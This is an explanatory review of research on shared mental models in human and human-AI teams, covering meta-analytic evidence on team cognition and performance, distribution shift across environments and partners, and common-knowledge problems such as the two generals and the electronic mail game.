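# Shared mental models in human-AI teams, and training across varied contexts

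## What team members share, and what changes when conditions shift

A shared mental model is the overlap in how team members understand their task and one another. Psychologists studying team training proposed the idea in the early 1990s and used it to explain how good teams can coordinate with few words. Researchers have since applied it to human-AI teams, in which at least one person and one AI system depend on each other's actions to reach a shared goal. A second body of research is about whether teams that train under varied conditions cope better with conditions they have never met.

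A three-person drone crew illustrates what a shared mental model covers. In *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, Bibyk, Blaha and Myers (2021) analysed the messages of such crews in a simulator. A pilot flies the aircraft, a navigator plans the route and a photographer works the camera, and they have 40 minutes to photograph as many ground targets as they can. For a picture to count, the aircraft must be within a set radius of the target, which may also have limits on airspeed and altitude. The navigator might type "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5", meaning a speed between 200 and 500 knots, an altitude between 1,000 and 2,000 feet and a radius of 5 nautical miles.

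That message works mostly because of what the team members already know and expect of each other. The navigator assumes that the pilot knows the abbreviations and units. If a target has no speed limit, the navigator may leave speed out, and the pilot has to read the omission as "no limit", not as "forgotten" or "still to come". The photographer cannot get a good picture while the aircraft is changing speed or height, so the photographer relies on the pilot to hold both steady before reaching the radius. The pilot relies on the navigator to send the limits early enough to do that.

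### Mental models, one person's and a team's

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews the theory and gives the usual definition of mental models as long-term knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory in the early 1980s. People can use a mental model to predict the effect of an action before taking it, as when the pilot works out what a late descent would do to the photograph before touching the controls. Researchers distinguish this long-term knowledge from situation awareness, which is knowledge of the current moment, such as the aircraft's present altitude.

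Mental models are simplifications, and some are wrong but work well enough in practice. Andrews and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's example of people who press the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than they need to. Because the extra presses always clear the calculator, nothing corrects the mistaken model behind them. Lim and Klein (2006) point out that models also differ between people in accuracy and coherence, because each reflects its owner's perception of reality.

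Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, carried the idea over to teams. Their hypothesis was that members with similar models of the task and of each other can predict what a teammate will need and do, and can act on the prediction without asking. In their words, which Andrews and colleagues quote, members can then "coordinate their actions and adapt their behavior to demands of the task". So the claim covered changing demands from the start. They proposed that each member may carry as many as four models, which in the drone crew would look something like this:

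- The task model covers what the crew has to do: photograph targets, within limits, before the time runs out.
- The equipment model covers how the technical systems work, for instance that the aircraft takes a while to climb.
- The team model covers what the teammates are like: this navigator is terse, that photographer likes a second pass.
- The team interaction model covers roles and channels: who sends the limits, to whom, and how often.

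Later authors usually combine the four into taskwork knowledge, which covers the job and its equipment, and teamwork knowledge, which covers who does what and who needs which information.

### Agreeing and being right

Team members can share a mental model that is wrong. Suppose the pilot and the photographer both wrongly believe that the camera works during a climb as long as the altitude at that instant is within the limits. Each will correctly predict what the other does. The pilot will keep climbing and the photographer will take the photo on cue, but the photo will be unusable.

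Similarity is how closely members' models agree with each other, and accuracy is how closely they agree with the facts or with an expert's model. Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000) illustrate the difference in *Measuring Team Knowledge* with an invented test of ten multiple-choice questions. The pilot and the navigator give the same answer to six, so their similarity is 60%. The pilot has four right and the navigator has six, an average accuracy of 50%. Both are right on the same four questions, so two of their six shared answers are wrong. A pair could have 100% similarity and no correct answers.

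A single similarity figure hides this, among other things. *Are you with me?* (2026), which presents a framework for detecting mismatches in team dialogue, criticizes earlier research in general for relying on overall agreement scores that do not distinguish one kind of misalignment from another. A forgotten fact and a false belief can lower a pair's score by the same amount, though they need different repairs.

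How much accuracy matters depends on what the knowledge is about. For a pure convention, such as which side to pass on in a corridor, team members only need to agree, but they can agree about an aircraft's flight characteristics and still be wrong. Some theorists define sharing by agreement alone, arguing that accuracy compares a member's knowledge with the world rather than with a teammate's. Andrews and colleagues think accuracy is worth measuring whether or not it belongs in the definition. That seems safer, since a crew can lose accuracy without losing agreement, or the reverse.

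### Knowing who knows what

"Share" is ambiguous here, because people share a belief by both having it but share a dessert by dividing it. Cooke and colleagues therefore speak of "team knowledge" instead. Their example of divided knowledge is an operating theatre, where the nurse and the surgeon need some knowledge in common, but the nurse does not need everything the surgeon knows and could hardly acquire it. What the nurse knows has to be compatible with what the surgeon knows, but need not be identical to it.

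Dividing knowledge among team members helps only if they know who has it. In what psychologists call transactive memory, members specialise in what they learn and remember, and each knows whom to ask for the rest. In the ten-question test, only the navigator knows the answers to two of the questions, and the pilot can use those answers only by knowing that the navigator has them. Neither member can answer another four questions, so asking each other won't help with those.

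Too much overlap in what team members know may even do harm. Cooke and colleagues report that the 1993 chapter already allowed that, beyond some point, common knowledge becomes a liability because it leads to groupthink. Also, a task usually goes to a team because it is too large for one person, so a team whose members all learn everything loses the advantage of dividing the work.

More fundamentally, stored knowledge may be the wrong thing to study. Cooke and colleagues imagine a cockpit in which the pilot knows of a threat at point A and the co-pilot knows of one at point B. If the co-pilot defers to rank and keeps quiet, the crew flies to B as though nobody knew of the threat there. If the two talk, they may work out that there is probably a third threat at C, which neither had known about. The pilot and co-pilot start with the same combined knowledge in both cases. After three experiments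 with drone crews, Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues (2004) concluded in *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control* that researchers should attend more to ongoing coordination and less to static knowledge. The two views are partly compatible, because people build their models by talking and talk more efficiently once they have them, but they imply different goals for training.

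### When one member is software

When one team member is a program, it is no longer obvious what "mental model" refers to. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) use "understands" to describe the representations an AI agent maintains and the actions it produces, without claiming that it comprehends the work as a human would. They distinguish between the person's mental model, the machine's representation, and whether the actions of the two fit together, which is the only one of the three that can be observed directly.

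"Sharing" covers at least three arrangements, and authors do not always say which they mean. The AI may hold a model of the person, such as an estimate of how busy the navigator is. The person may hold a model of the AI, including where it tends to fail. Or designers may build in a common representation of the task, such as a plan or specification that both sides read and edit. An AI can have a model of its user without the user having a model of it, and much software involves neither. Andrews and colleagues observe that an AI built for a specific task generally has something that could be called a task model but no team model, since it makes no inferences about the people using it.

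Andrews and colleagues also criticise two robotics projects for describing a shared mental model as something that a single robot possesses. Under the original definition, it is a relation between team members' models. A robot may have a rich model of its human partner, but nobody can tell whether any of it is shared until someone compares it with what the partner actually knows. They use the term only for the parts of the two models that produce equivalent expectations about the task and about each other. As of 2022, they knew of no study that had taken measurements from both the human and AI members of a team.

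The relation is also lopsided. In their account, prior knowledge, the task, the teammates, and the designer or researcher who set the team up all shape each member's model, but the designer has by far the largest influence on the AI's. Where the designer has fixed the AI's behaviour, the person cannot negotiate it and has to learn it. On those points, how similar the two models are depends on how accurately the person understands what the AI does. For example, one experiment by Bibyk and colleagues included an artificial pilot that had trouble connecting references across several messages, so the experimenters told every navigator to put all the details of a waypoint into one message. In the experiments without that instruction, crews often spread the limits over several messages and left out those that did not apply.

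Parts of the 2022 review are out of date. It assumes that engineers must explicitly create every relevant capability of an AI system, and that such a system cannot be interviewed. Language models can now discuss almost any task and will fill in a questionnaire on request, though their answers may not match what they go on to do. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) sketches what an AI partner might report under each of the four headings from 1993. Under equipment, for example, the AI would give a warning and add that it is over-sensitive to noise in this type of data. Tong's sketch is a proposal and has not been tested by experiment.

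Sharing a representation does not guarantee a shared understanding either. Lindley and colleagues argue that a plan in a shared folder can stay the same while its significance for the work changes, and that an agent reading the folder cannot reliably tell when this has happened. They cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files of background context raised the cost of running AI agents and did not generally improve their success. Their own framework rests on two team studies and their experience with a shared repository, and they have not yet tested it prospectively. But the problem they describe, that team members can draw different conclusions from the same file, is an old one, because a crew needs prior knowledge to understand a message.

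### When conditions shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system met in training and those it meets in use. For a single program that usually means new inputs. A team can also meet new teammates, and a little notation keeps the cases apart. Call a member's policy the rule that takes what the member has seen so far and gives the next action. Let $\pi_H$ be the person's policy, $\pi_A$ the AI's policy, and $e$ the environment, meaning the task, how it responds to actions, and how it awards points. The team's expected score is then

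$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A,e)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_e(s_t,a^H_t,a^A_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^A_t$ are the two members' actions, and $r_e$ is the number of points earned at that step. The expectation averages over chance, both in the environment and in the members' choices.

A toy case shows why all three arguments matter. A person and a robot carry a table towards a left and a right doorway. They cannot speak, and each pushes towards one doorway. They score 1 if both push towards the same open doorway and 0 otherwise. In training, both doorways are open, and the pair settles into going right. Here, $e'$ is the same room with the right doorway locked, and $\pi_H'$ is a new person who habitually goes left.

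| Condition | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $J(\pi_H,\pi_A,e)$ | 1 | Both push right and pass through |
| Environment shift, $J(\pi_H,\pi_A,e')$ | 0 | Both push right, into a locked door |
| Partner shift, $J(\pi_H',\pi_A,e)$ | 0 | The robot pushes right, the new person left |
| Both, $J(\pi_H',\pi_A,e')$ | 0 | The robot pushes towards the locked door, the new person towards the open one |

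The two zeros in the middle have different causes. With the door locked, the old partners still agree completely, but their taskwork knowledge is no longer accurate. With a new partner, both members know the room perfectly and neither is less skilled than before, but their teamwork knowledge has failed.

The remedies also differ. Suppose the designers lock a doorway at random during practice and let both members see which. The pair can learn to take whichever doorway is open, and to go right if both are. This prepares them for the environment shift and for the combined case, where only one doorway is open. It doesn't help the robot when both doorways are open and a new partner goes left. For that, the robot would need practice with several partners, or some way to detect which doorway its current partner favors.

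Partner shift can occur even with a familiar partner, as when a person's AI system is updated overnight and its policy changes from $\pi_A$ to $\pi_A'$. A pilot who changes drone crews faces a mild form of partner shift, since Bibyk and colleagues found that crews tended to settle on an order for giving speed, altitude and radius, and that this order differed between crews. A change of environment can also look to the AI like a change of partner. For example, a navigator with twice the usual number of targets may leave out details that they never left out during practice. The navigator's policy is the same as before, but the AI has never observed what that policy produces under load.

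Research on such teams bears on three questions. The first is whether more overlap between members' models raises $J$ and, if so, which overlap is responsible. This includes how much members must know about each other's knowledge, up to the limiting case of common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The second is whether varied practice raises $J$ in environments or with partners that the practice did not include; experimenters have compared drilling a single routine with swapping roles and with deliberately disturbing the task. The third is whether the answers carry over to human-AI teams, since much of the evidence comes from crews in which $\pi_A$ belonged to another person, and teammates could ask that person what they meant.

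## Human teams: how much shared mental models help

To test whether overlap between teammates' mental models improves team performance, researchers must first measure that overlap. They usually ask each member separately to judge how the parts of the job relate to each other, then compute how closely their judgements match.

### From ratings to networks

The procedure starts with a list of concepts from an analysis of the task. For the drone crew, these might be airspeed, altitude, target radius, camera settings, picture sharpness, route, fuel and time left. Each member then rates how closely the concepts in each pair are related. One published scale, reproduced in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022), runs from −4, when more of one concept means less of the other, to +4, when the two have to rise together. Eight concepts make 28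 pairs and twenty make 190, so it helps to keep the list short.

An algorithm called Pathfinder reduces such a grid of ratings to a network of the strongest links. It treats each rating as a distance, short for closely related concepts and long for loosely related ones, and drops the direct link between two concepts if a path through other concepts is shorter. Under the usual settings, a path is only as long as its longest single step. Suppose the photographer's ratings put altitude at distance 2 from picture sharpness, sharpness at distance 3 from camera settings, and altitude at distance 6 from camera settings. The path through sharpness has length 3, which is shorter than 6, so Pathfinder drops the direct link between altitude and camera settings and leaves them connected only through sharpness.

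Researchers can then compare two members by the links they share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of links in the two networks, their similarity is

$$S(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the pilot's network has 8 links, the navigator's has 7, and 5 of these are in both. Together they have 8 + 7 − 5 = 10 distinct links, so the similarity is 5/10, or 0.5. Two networks of the same sizes with links placed at random among eight concepts would share about two links, for a similarity of roughly 0.15, so this pair agrees far more than chance would predict. To measure accuracy, researchers compare a person's network with an expert's instead of a teammate's. The formula gives every link the same weight, even though a link the navigator lacks may be the one the crew needs most.

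*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) also describes methods other than Pathfinder. In some studies, people sorted cards into piles or arranged concepts on a map. In a few, researchers extracted the concepts from what people said in their own words. Another program, UCINET, can correlate two members' grids of ratings directly.

Questionnaires are quicker. Some contain statements about the task, and researchers check how closely the members' answers agree. Others ask whether members feel that they agree, with items such as "We understand each other". Members can feel that they agree when they don't. If the pilot thinks a "low pass" is at 1,000 feet and the photographer thinks it is at 500, both may still tick "strongly agree". Van Rensburg and colleagues accept this, but argue that perceived agreement is worth measuring because a team that doesn't know it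 agrees can't make much use of its agreement. They cite a study in which perceived sharing was associated with greater team viability and measured sharing with better performance, so the two kinds of measure are not interchangeable.

### How strong the link is

*The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance* (Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner, 2000) reports a study of 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew a series of missions in a PC flight-combat simulator. Each student filled in rating grids alone, and a network program computed how closely the partners' ratings matched, separately for the task and for the team. Pairs that matched better on either later had better team process, meaning what members do together, such as coordinating and planning, and they also performed better. Once the analysis allowed for team process, the match between models did not improve the prediction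 of effectiveness. This fits the theory that shared knowledge helps a team by helping its members coordinate.

The link was probably weak. The tables of DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus include only one study that used UCINET, and it has 56 teams, so it is almost certainly this one. Its correlations are .17 with process and .14 with performance. With so few teams, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±.25.

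DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies of shared mental models, which gives a more precise estimate than a single study can. Across 19 correlations covering 1,363 teams, the average correlation between sharing and performance was .33. The raw average was .29, and the higher figure corrects for unreliable measurement, which weakens observed correlations. If sharing and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .33 means that about 61% of teams with above-median sharing also perform above the median, compared with 39% of other teams. That is a real advantage, but sharing accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in performance.

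Three broader analyses cover "team cognition", which includes transactive memory, the knowledge of who knows what. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) roughly doubled that database. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) used 107 studies to examine which kinds of team show the strongest link between team cognition and performance. The correlations with performance were as follows.

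| Analysis | Shared mental models | Team cognition of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 23 studies | .33 | – |
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 65 studies | .32 | .38 |
| Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues | .39 | .35 |
| Niler and colleagues | – | .35 |

These figures agree well, but they aren't fully independent, because both later research teams extended the 2010 database. The larger 2010 analysis also tested whether team cognition helped explain performance beyond the effects of morale and teamwork. Cohesion and team process together explained 11.6% of the variance in performance, and adding cognition raised that to 18.4%.

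One result did reverse. In 2010 transactive memory correlated more strongly with performance than shared models did (.44 against .32), but in 2017 it correlated less strongly (.29 against .39). Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's more specialised and scattered teams depend more on a shared understanding of the work. They may be right, but the newer studies may also have measured things differently, which alone can shift these correlations by as much.

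### Why the measure matters

The larger 2010 analysis allows a check on this because it groups the studies by how researchers measured the models and by how they measured performance. Some studies used an objective score, such as the number of targets destroyed, and others used ratings by supervisors or the team itself. The number of correlations behind each average is in brackets.

| Measure of shared mental models | Objective score | Rated performance |
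|---|---|---|
| Structure, as with Pathfinder | .29 (13) | .32 (3) |
| Questionnaire | .23 (13) | .44 (6) |

Questionnaire measures of shared mental models are more strongly related to performance when performance is also rated subjectively (.44) than when it is scored objectively (.23). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus offer two explanations. People who like their team may rate it highly on everything, and supervisors may give teams credit for looking well coordinated, in which case .44 is inflated. Or objective scores may depend too much on things outside the team's control, in which case .23 is too low. The first explanation seems more likely, so the figures for objective scores are the safer guide.

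When the same people report both that they agree and that the team does well, the second report is a poor check on the first.

Niler and colleagues found a wider gap in their larger database. Questionnaire measures correlated with performance at .35 in teams with a clear leader and .50 in teams without one. The correlations for structural measures were .26 and .22.

For team process, the pattern is reversed. In the 23-study analysis, process correlated at .31 with similarity measured by Pathfinder and at −.05 with similarity measured by questionnaire. This is plausibly because coordination depends on how a person's knowledge is organized, which a list of separate ratings does not capture. But the first figure is based on only three correlations and the second on five, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine-grained comparisons between methods.

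### Which teams benefit

Lim and Klein cite theorists who expected shared mental models to help most when work is urgent and a team has no time to talk. On that view, they should help action teams, such as combat units and surgical teams, the most and decision-making committees the least.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus predicted that shared mental models would be most strongly related to performance in action teams, but found the weakest relationship there. The correlation was .25 in action teams, .40 in decision-making teams and .52 in project teams, though the last figure comes from only three correlations. Action teams did show a stronger link between shared models and team process than decision-making teams (.33 against .15). Members of action teams who share a model therefore seem to coordinate better, but less of the benefit carries over to performance, perhaps because performance also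 depends on individual skill, such as a gunner's aim.

The average correlation between team cognition and performance was .35 for teams in one place, .27 for scattered teams, and .23 for teams in one place whose members communicated through technology. The last two averages rest on three and ten correlations, respectively. Niler and colleagues had expected team cognition to matter more for members who work apart, because they have fewer chances to notice and repair a misunderstanding. How long members had worked together also made little difference, with a correlation of .31 for teams that had existed for hours and .30 for those that had existed for years.

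The best-known argument for shared mental models is that they let experts coordinate without talking. The pooled correlations support this argument less than the overall average suggests, but they don't refute the theory, because researchers also tend to use different measures for different kinds of teams. For a crew like the one in the drone simulator, a correlation of .25 is a better starting guess than .39.

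### Whether agreement causes success

A correlation would also appear if success produced the agreement. A drone crew that photographs ten targets in its first session will probably keep its routine, and by the third session its members' ratings will match. A crew that keeps failing will keep changing its methods, and its members may each remember a different one. Learning speed could also produce both success and agreement, since two quick learners will soon understand the simulator well enough to perform well and agree about how it works.

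Mathieu and colleagues related the models to later process and performance, so the later success cannot have caused the earlier agreement. But the pairs flew a series of missions, and early success or ability could have affected both agreement and later performance. In the larger 2010 analysis, the correlation between agreement and performance was nearly the same in experiments (.31) as in other studies (.32). But experimenters who assign teams to different kinds of training do not assign them a level of agreement, so the correlation in an experiment can have the same hidden causes as one from the field.

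Better evidence comes from comparing trained teams with untrained ones. Much of it concerns cross-training, in which members learn each other's roles. In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (1996), researchers randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to cross-training or no cross-training, under high or low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. In *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (1998), Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues studied 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that rotating members through the positions was an effective way to cross-train them.

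Better teamwork or a higher score doesn't show that mental models changed. Marks, Sabella, Burke and Zaccaro measured the models as well, in two simulation experiments in 2002 with 45 and 49 teams. They had participants rate pairs of concepts and ran the ratings through Pathfinder, according to their method as quoted by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus. In both experiments, cross-training made members' models of how the team interacts more similar, and shared models were linked to performance through coordination, as in the flight simulator. The two experiments gave different results on how deep the cross-training had to go.

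This shows that training can raise agreement, and makes it more likely that agreement affects performance. It does not isolate the effect of agreement, because a pilot who has spent an hour as navigator knows more about navigation as well as about the navigator. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to hold each person's knowledge constant and vary only how well it matches their crewmates' knowledge. For example, every member could learn an equally good order for sending speed, altitude and radius, with crewmates learning the same order in half the crews and different orders in the other half.

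Sabella, in *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, found that cross-training made team members' mental models both more accurate and more similar, but that only accuracy predicted how well members coordinated. Neither predicted how much they backed each other up. In that study, the models may have become more similar because members were learning the right answer.

Two accurate networks must be somewhat similar. Suppose an expert's network has 7 links, and the pilot and navigator each have 6 of them plus one wrong link. Each then shares 6 of 8 distinct links with the expert, an accuracy of 0.75. Even if they miss different links and add different wrong ones, they share 5 of 9 distinct links with each other, so their similarity is at least 0.56. But similar networks can both be inaccurate, because two people can make the same mistakes.

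The pooled results give no reason to rank similarity above accuracy, despite the often repeated claim that teams with accurate but dissimilar models do worse than teams with similar but less accurate ones. That claim could only apply to teams of middling accuracy or to tasks with several good solutions, because very accurate members cannot have very dissimilar models when there is one right answer. In the larger 2010 analysis, similarity correlated with performance at .30 and accuracy at .34. The correlation for similarity also varied more across settings, with an estimated range for the middle 80% of .05 to .54, against .21 to .47 for accuracy. Some studies can therefore be expected to find no benefit from similarity. But these averages treat similarity and accuracy separately, and a proper test would have to compare teams that have one without the other.

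### When the task is new

Most of these studies tested teams on the kind of task they had practised, but *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu, 2000) compared teams in routine and novel environments. The researchers formed 237 undergraduates into 79 three-person tank platoons in a simple simulation, and also varied whether the teams were trained in how to interact and what briefing their leader gave. Both the training and the briefings affected the members' mental models, and teams with better models communicated and performed better.

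Marks and colleagues also found that mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in the novel environment than in the routine one. The original theory depends most on this result. In a familiar setting, a platoon can succeed by repeating a memorised sequence, whether or not its members agree on why it works. When the sequence stops working, the members have to guess what the others will do while they find a new one.

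The experimenters set how novel the environment was, so the difference can't be explained just by different types of team facing different work. Within each environment, however, the link between shared mental models and performance is still a correlation, and the data all come from students in one simulation. The result also concerns a change of environment, so it provides little evidence about the effect of changing partners.

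There is weaker evidence that cross-training helps under changed conditions. The 1996 researchers expected its benefit to depend on workload, and Sabella expected it to depend on the complexity of the environment. Neither prediction held, though studies with samples of this size can easily miss such an interaction. Later experiments with drone crews directly tested practice under disruption, which differs from learning a teammate's job.

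## Common knowledge: the two generals and the electronic mail game

Two people's mental models can match without either person knowing it. This matters when acting alone is dangerous, because each will then act only if confident that the other will too. The usual illustration is a story about two generals, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Halpern and Moses (1990) later analysed it formally in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*.

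Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley that holds the enemy. If both attack at the same time, they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or captured.

General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. Both generals now know the plan, but A doesn't know that B has it, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement arrives too, but B can't tell that it did, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A would therefore have to confirm receiving it, and then A wouldn't know whether the confirmation had arrived. Even if every message gets through, the generals never reach a point at which both can safely attack.

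### Levels of knowing

Let $\varphi$ be some fact, such as A's wish to attack at dawn, and write $E\varphi$ for "everyone in the group knows $\varphi$". Then $E^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$, and $E^3\varphi$ adds another level. Common knowledge requires every level:

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The philosopher David Lewis used the idea in 1969 to explain conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in 1976. Each message that gets through adds one level. The generals have $E\varphi$ after the first message and $E^2\varphi$ after the acknowledgement, but no finite number of messages gives them $C\varphi$.

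The extra levels can make a practical difference, as Halpern and Moses show with an old puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and this time both say yes. Alice has reasoned that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that the mud was his. Bob has reasoned the same way.

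Both children already knew what their father announced, since each could see a muddy face. But until he spoke, Alice thought Bob might be seeing a clean face, so she didn't know that he knew. If the father had told each child the same thing in private, neither could ever have answered yes.

### Why messages cannot supply the missing levels

Unlike the two children, who need only two levels, the generals need all of them. To prove this, suppose some rule tells the generals when to attack and never leaves one of them to attack alone. Let $n$ be the smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. It can't be zero, because they began without a plan. The sender of the $n$th message can't see whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. Since the rule never leaves anyone to attack alone, the other general must also attack, even if the message didn't arrive. But then $n-1$ messages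 would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of $n$. So no such rule ever leads to an attack.

Halpern and Moses prove more generally that when messages may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages arriving. The same holds if every message arrives but there is no limit on how late it can be. Strictly speaking, even the father's announcement does not create common knowledge, because the children may take it in at slightly different moments.

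Since people and computers coordinate all the time, Halpern and Moses conclude that most tasks need something weaker than common knowledge. Generals who accept a small risk have an easy solution. General A can commit to attacking and send three messengers, each with a 10% chance of capture. All three are captured on one night in a thousand, on average, and on the other nights both divisions attack.

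### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that players who are willing to take risks, and who weigh them sensibly, can still fail to act together. In a simplified version with the same two generals, the enemy may be weak or strong, and only General A can see which.

| | Enemy weak | Enemy strong |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | Each gains 10 | Each loses 15 |
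| One attacks | Attacker loses 15, the other gets 0 | Attacker loses 15, the other gets 0 |
| Both hold | Each gets 0 | Each gets 0 |

If the enemy is strong, A's computer sends nothing. If the enemy is weak, A's computer sends B's computer a message, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with probability $\varepsilon$. Each general sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. In this example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the chance of a strong enemy is 51%, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

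1. If A's computer has sent nothing, A knows that the enemy is strong, and holds.
2. Suppose B has received nothing. Either the enemy is strong (probability 0.51), or the enemy is weak and the message went missing (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). That makes a strong enemy about 91% likely, so B holds.
3. Suppose A's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message went missing, with probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and the reply went missing, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The probability that it was the message is therefore

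$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}$$

   or about 0.53. In that case B has received nothing and will hold. At best, then, attacking is worth 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 15, or about −3, so A holds.
4. Suppose B's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, the reply probably went missing. In that case A is in the position of step 3 and will hold, so B holds too.

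The argument then repeats without end, so neither general ever attacks. More reliable equipment doesn't help, because $1/(2-\varepsilon)$ is more than one half however small $\varepsilon$ is. If one message in a hundred goes missing, the computers exchange a hundred on average. The generals then know that the enemy is weak, know that they know it, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still don't attack. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, each would do best to attack as long as the other did. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity, since knowledge to any finite depth leads to a different prediction from common knowledge. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds with more realistic message timing and with more players.

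The result depends on the stakes. If the payoff for attacking alone were −5 instead of −15, attacking in step 3 could be worth about +2, provided B attacks after replying, and the chain could stop there.

The result also depends on the endless replies. Suppose A's computer sends one message and B's computer never answers. A expects no answer, so hearing none leaves A 90% sure that the message arrived. If B attacks on receiving it, A's expected payoff from attacking is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5. With automatic replies, A expects an answer, and silence makes it less likely that the message arrived. The acknowledgements meant to reassure the generals therefore prevent them from acting. A limit agreed in advance would solve this, since whoever sends the last permitted message expects no answer.

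Another solution is to change who informs whom. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding action if messages rarely fail. With the payoffs above, a general who hears from the mediator can attack whenever fewer than 40% of messages go missing. The paper concludes that the way players communicate matters more than how many levels of knowledge they reach.

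### Being fairly sure together

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced the certainty in common knowledge with high probability. Kajii and Morris's *Common p-Belief* (1997) defines an event as common *p*-belief when everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to the whole group doing so, and so on without end. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, summarises the result: when *p* is close to 1, common *p*-belief supports approximately the same behaviour as common knowledge. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, report that perfect coordination requires common knowledge, but few teams need perfect coordination.

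Common *p*-belief differs from having many levels of knowledge. Suppose the mediator's messages fail 10% of the time and both generals have received theirs. Neither knows that the other has heard, so they have only one level of knowledge. But whenever both have heard, each is 90% sure that both have, so the enemy's weakness is common 0.9-belief. After a hundred emails, the generals have dozens of levels of knowledge, but the enemy's weakness is not common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more. Whoever sent the last message thinks it was probably lost, and the same doubt arises at every earlier step.

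### What people do

In 2014, Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from shared knowledge. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes their online game, in which one player was a butcher and the other a baker. They could work separately for a small, certain profit or try to make hot dogs together for a larger one. Some participants learned only that conditions favoured working together. Others also learned that their partner knew this, or that their partner knew that they knew. A fourth group heard this over a loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge.

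About 15% of people with private knowledge tried to work together, compared with about 50% of those with shared knowledge and 85% of those with common knowledge. Common knowledge has a large effect, but it doesn't guarantee success. If partners with common knowledge decide independently, both try in about 72% of pairs and only one tries in about 26%.

Unlike these participants, who were told what kind of knowledge they had, the 802 people in Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet's *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) had to work it out. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to allow for a colleague who arrives at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to allow for a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and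 has that same concern, and the reasoning repeats for every earlier arrival time. As in the email game, the pair can be sure of making the same choice only if both always go to their offices.

The 680 participants recruited online started with $10 and played up to ten rounds. Meeting in the canteen cost each player as little as 1 cent and going to the offices as little as 2 cents, but a mismatch could cost $9.21. A pair who always went to their offices, and said they were certain of each other's choices, would have kept $9.80 each. On average, players kept $2.36, and more than half lost everything. Across the main experiments, when someone arrived at 8:50, one player went to the canteen and the other to the office in almost half the pairs. Experience hardly changed what people did. When asked afterwards about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before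 9:00. Fewer than 4% realized that no arrival time makes the canteen completely safe.

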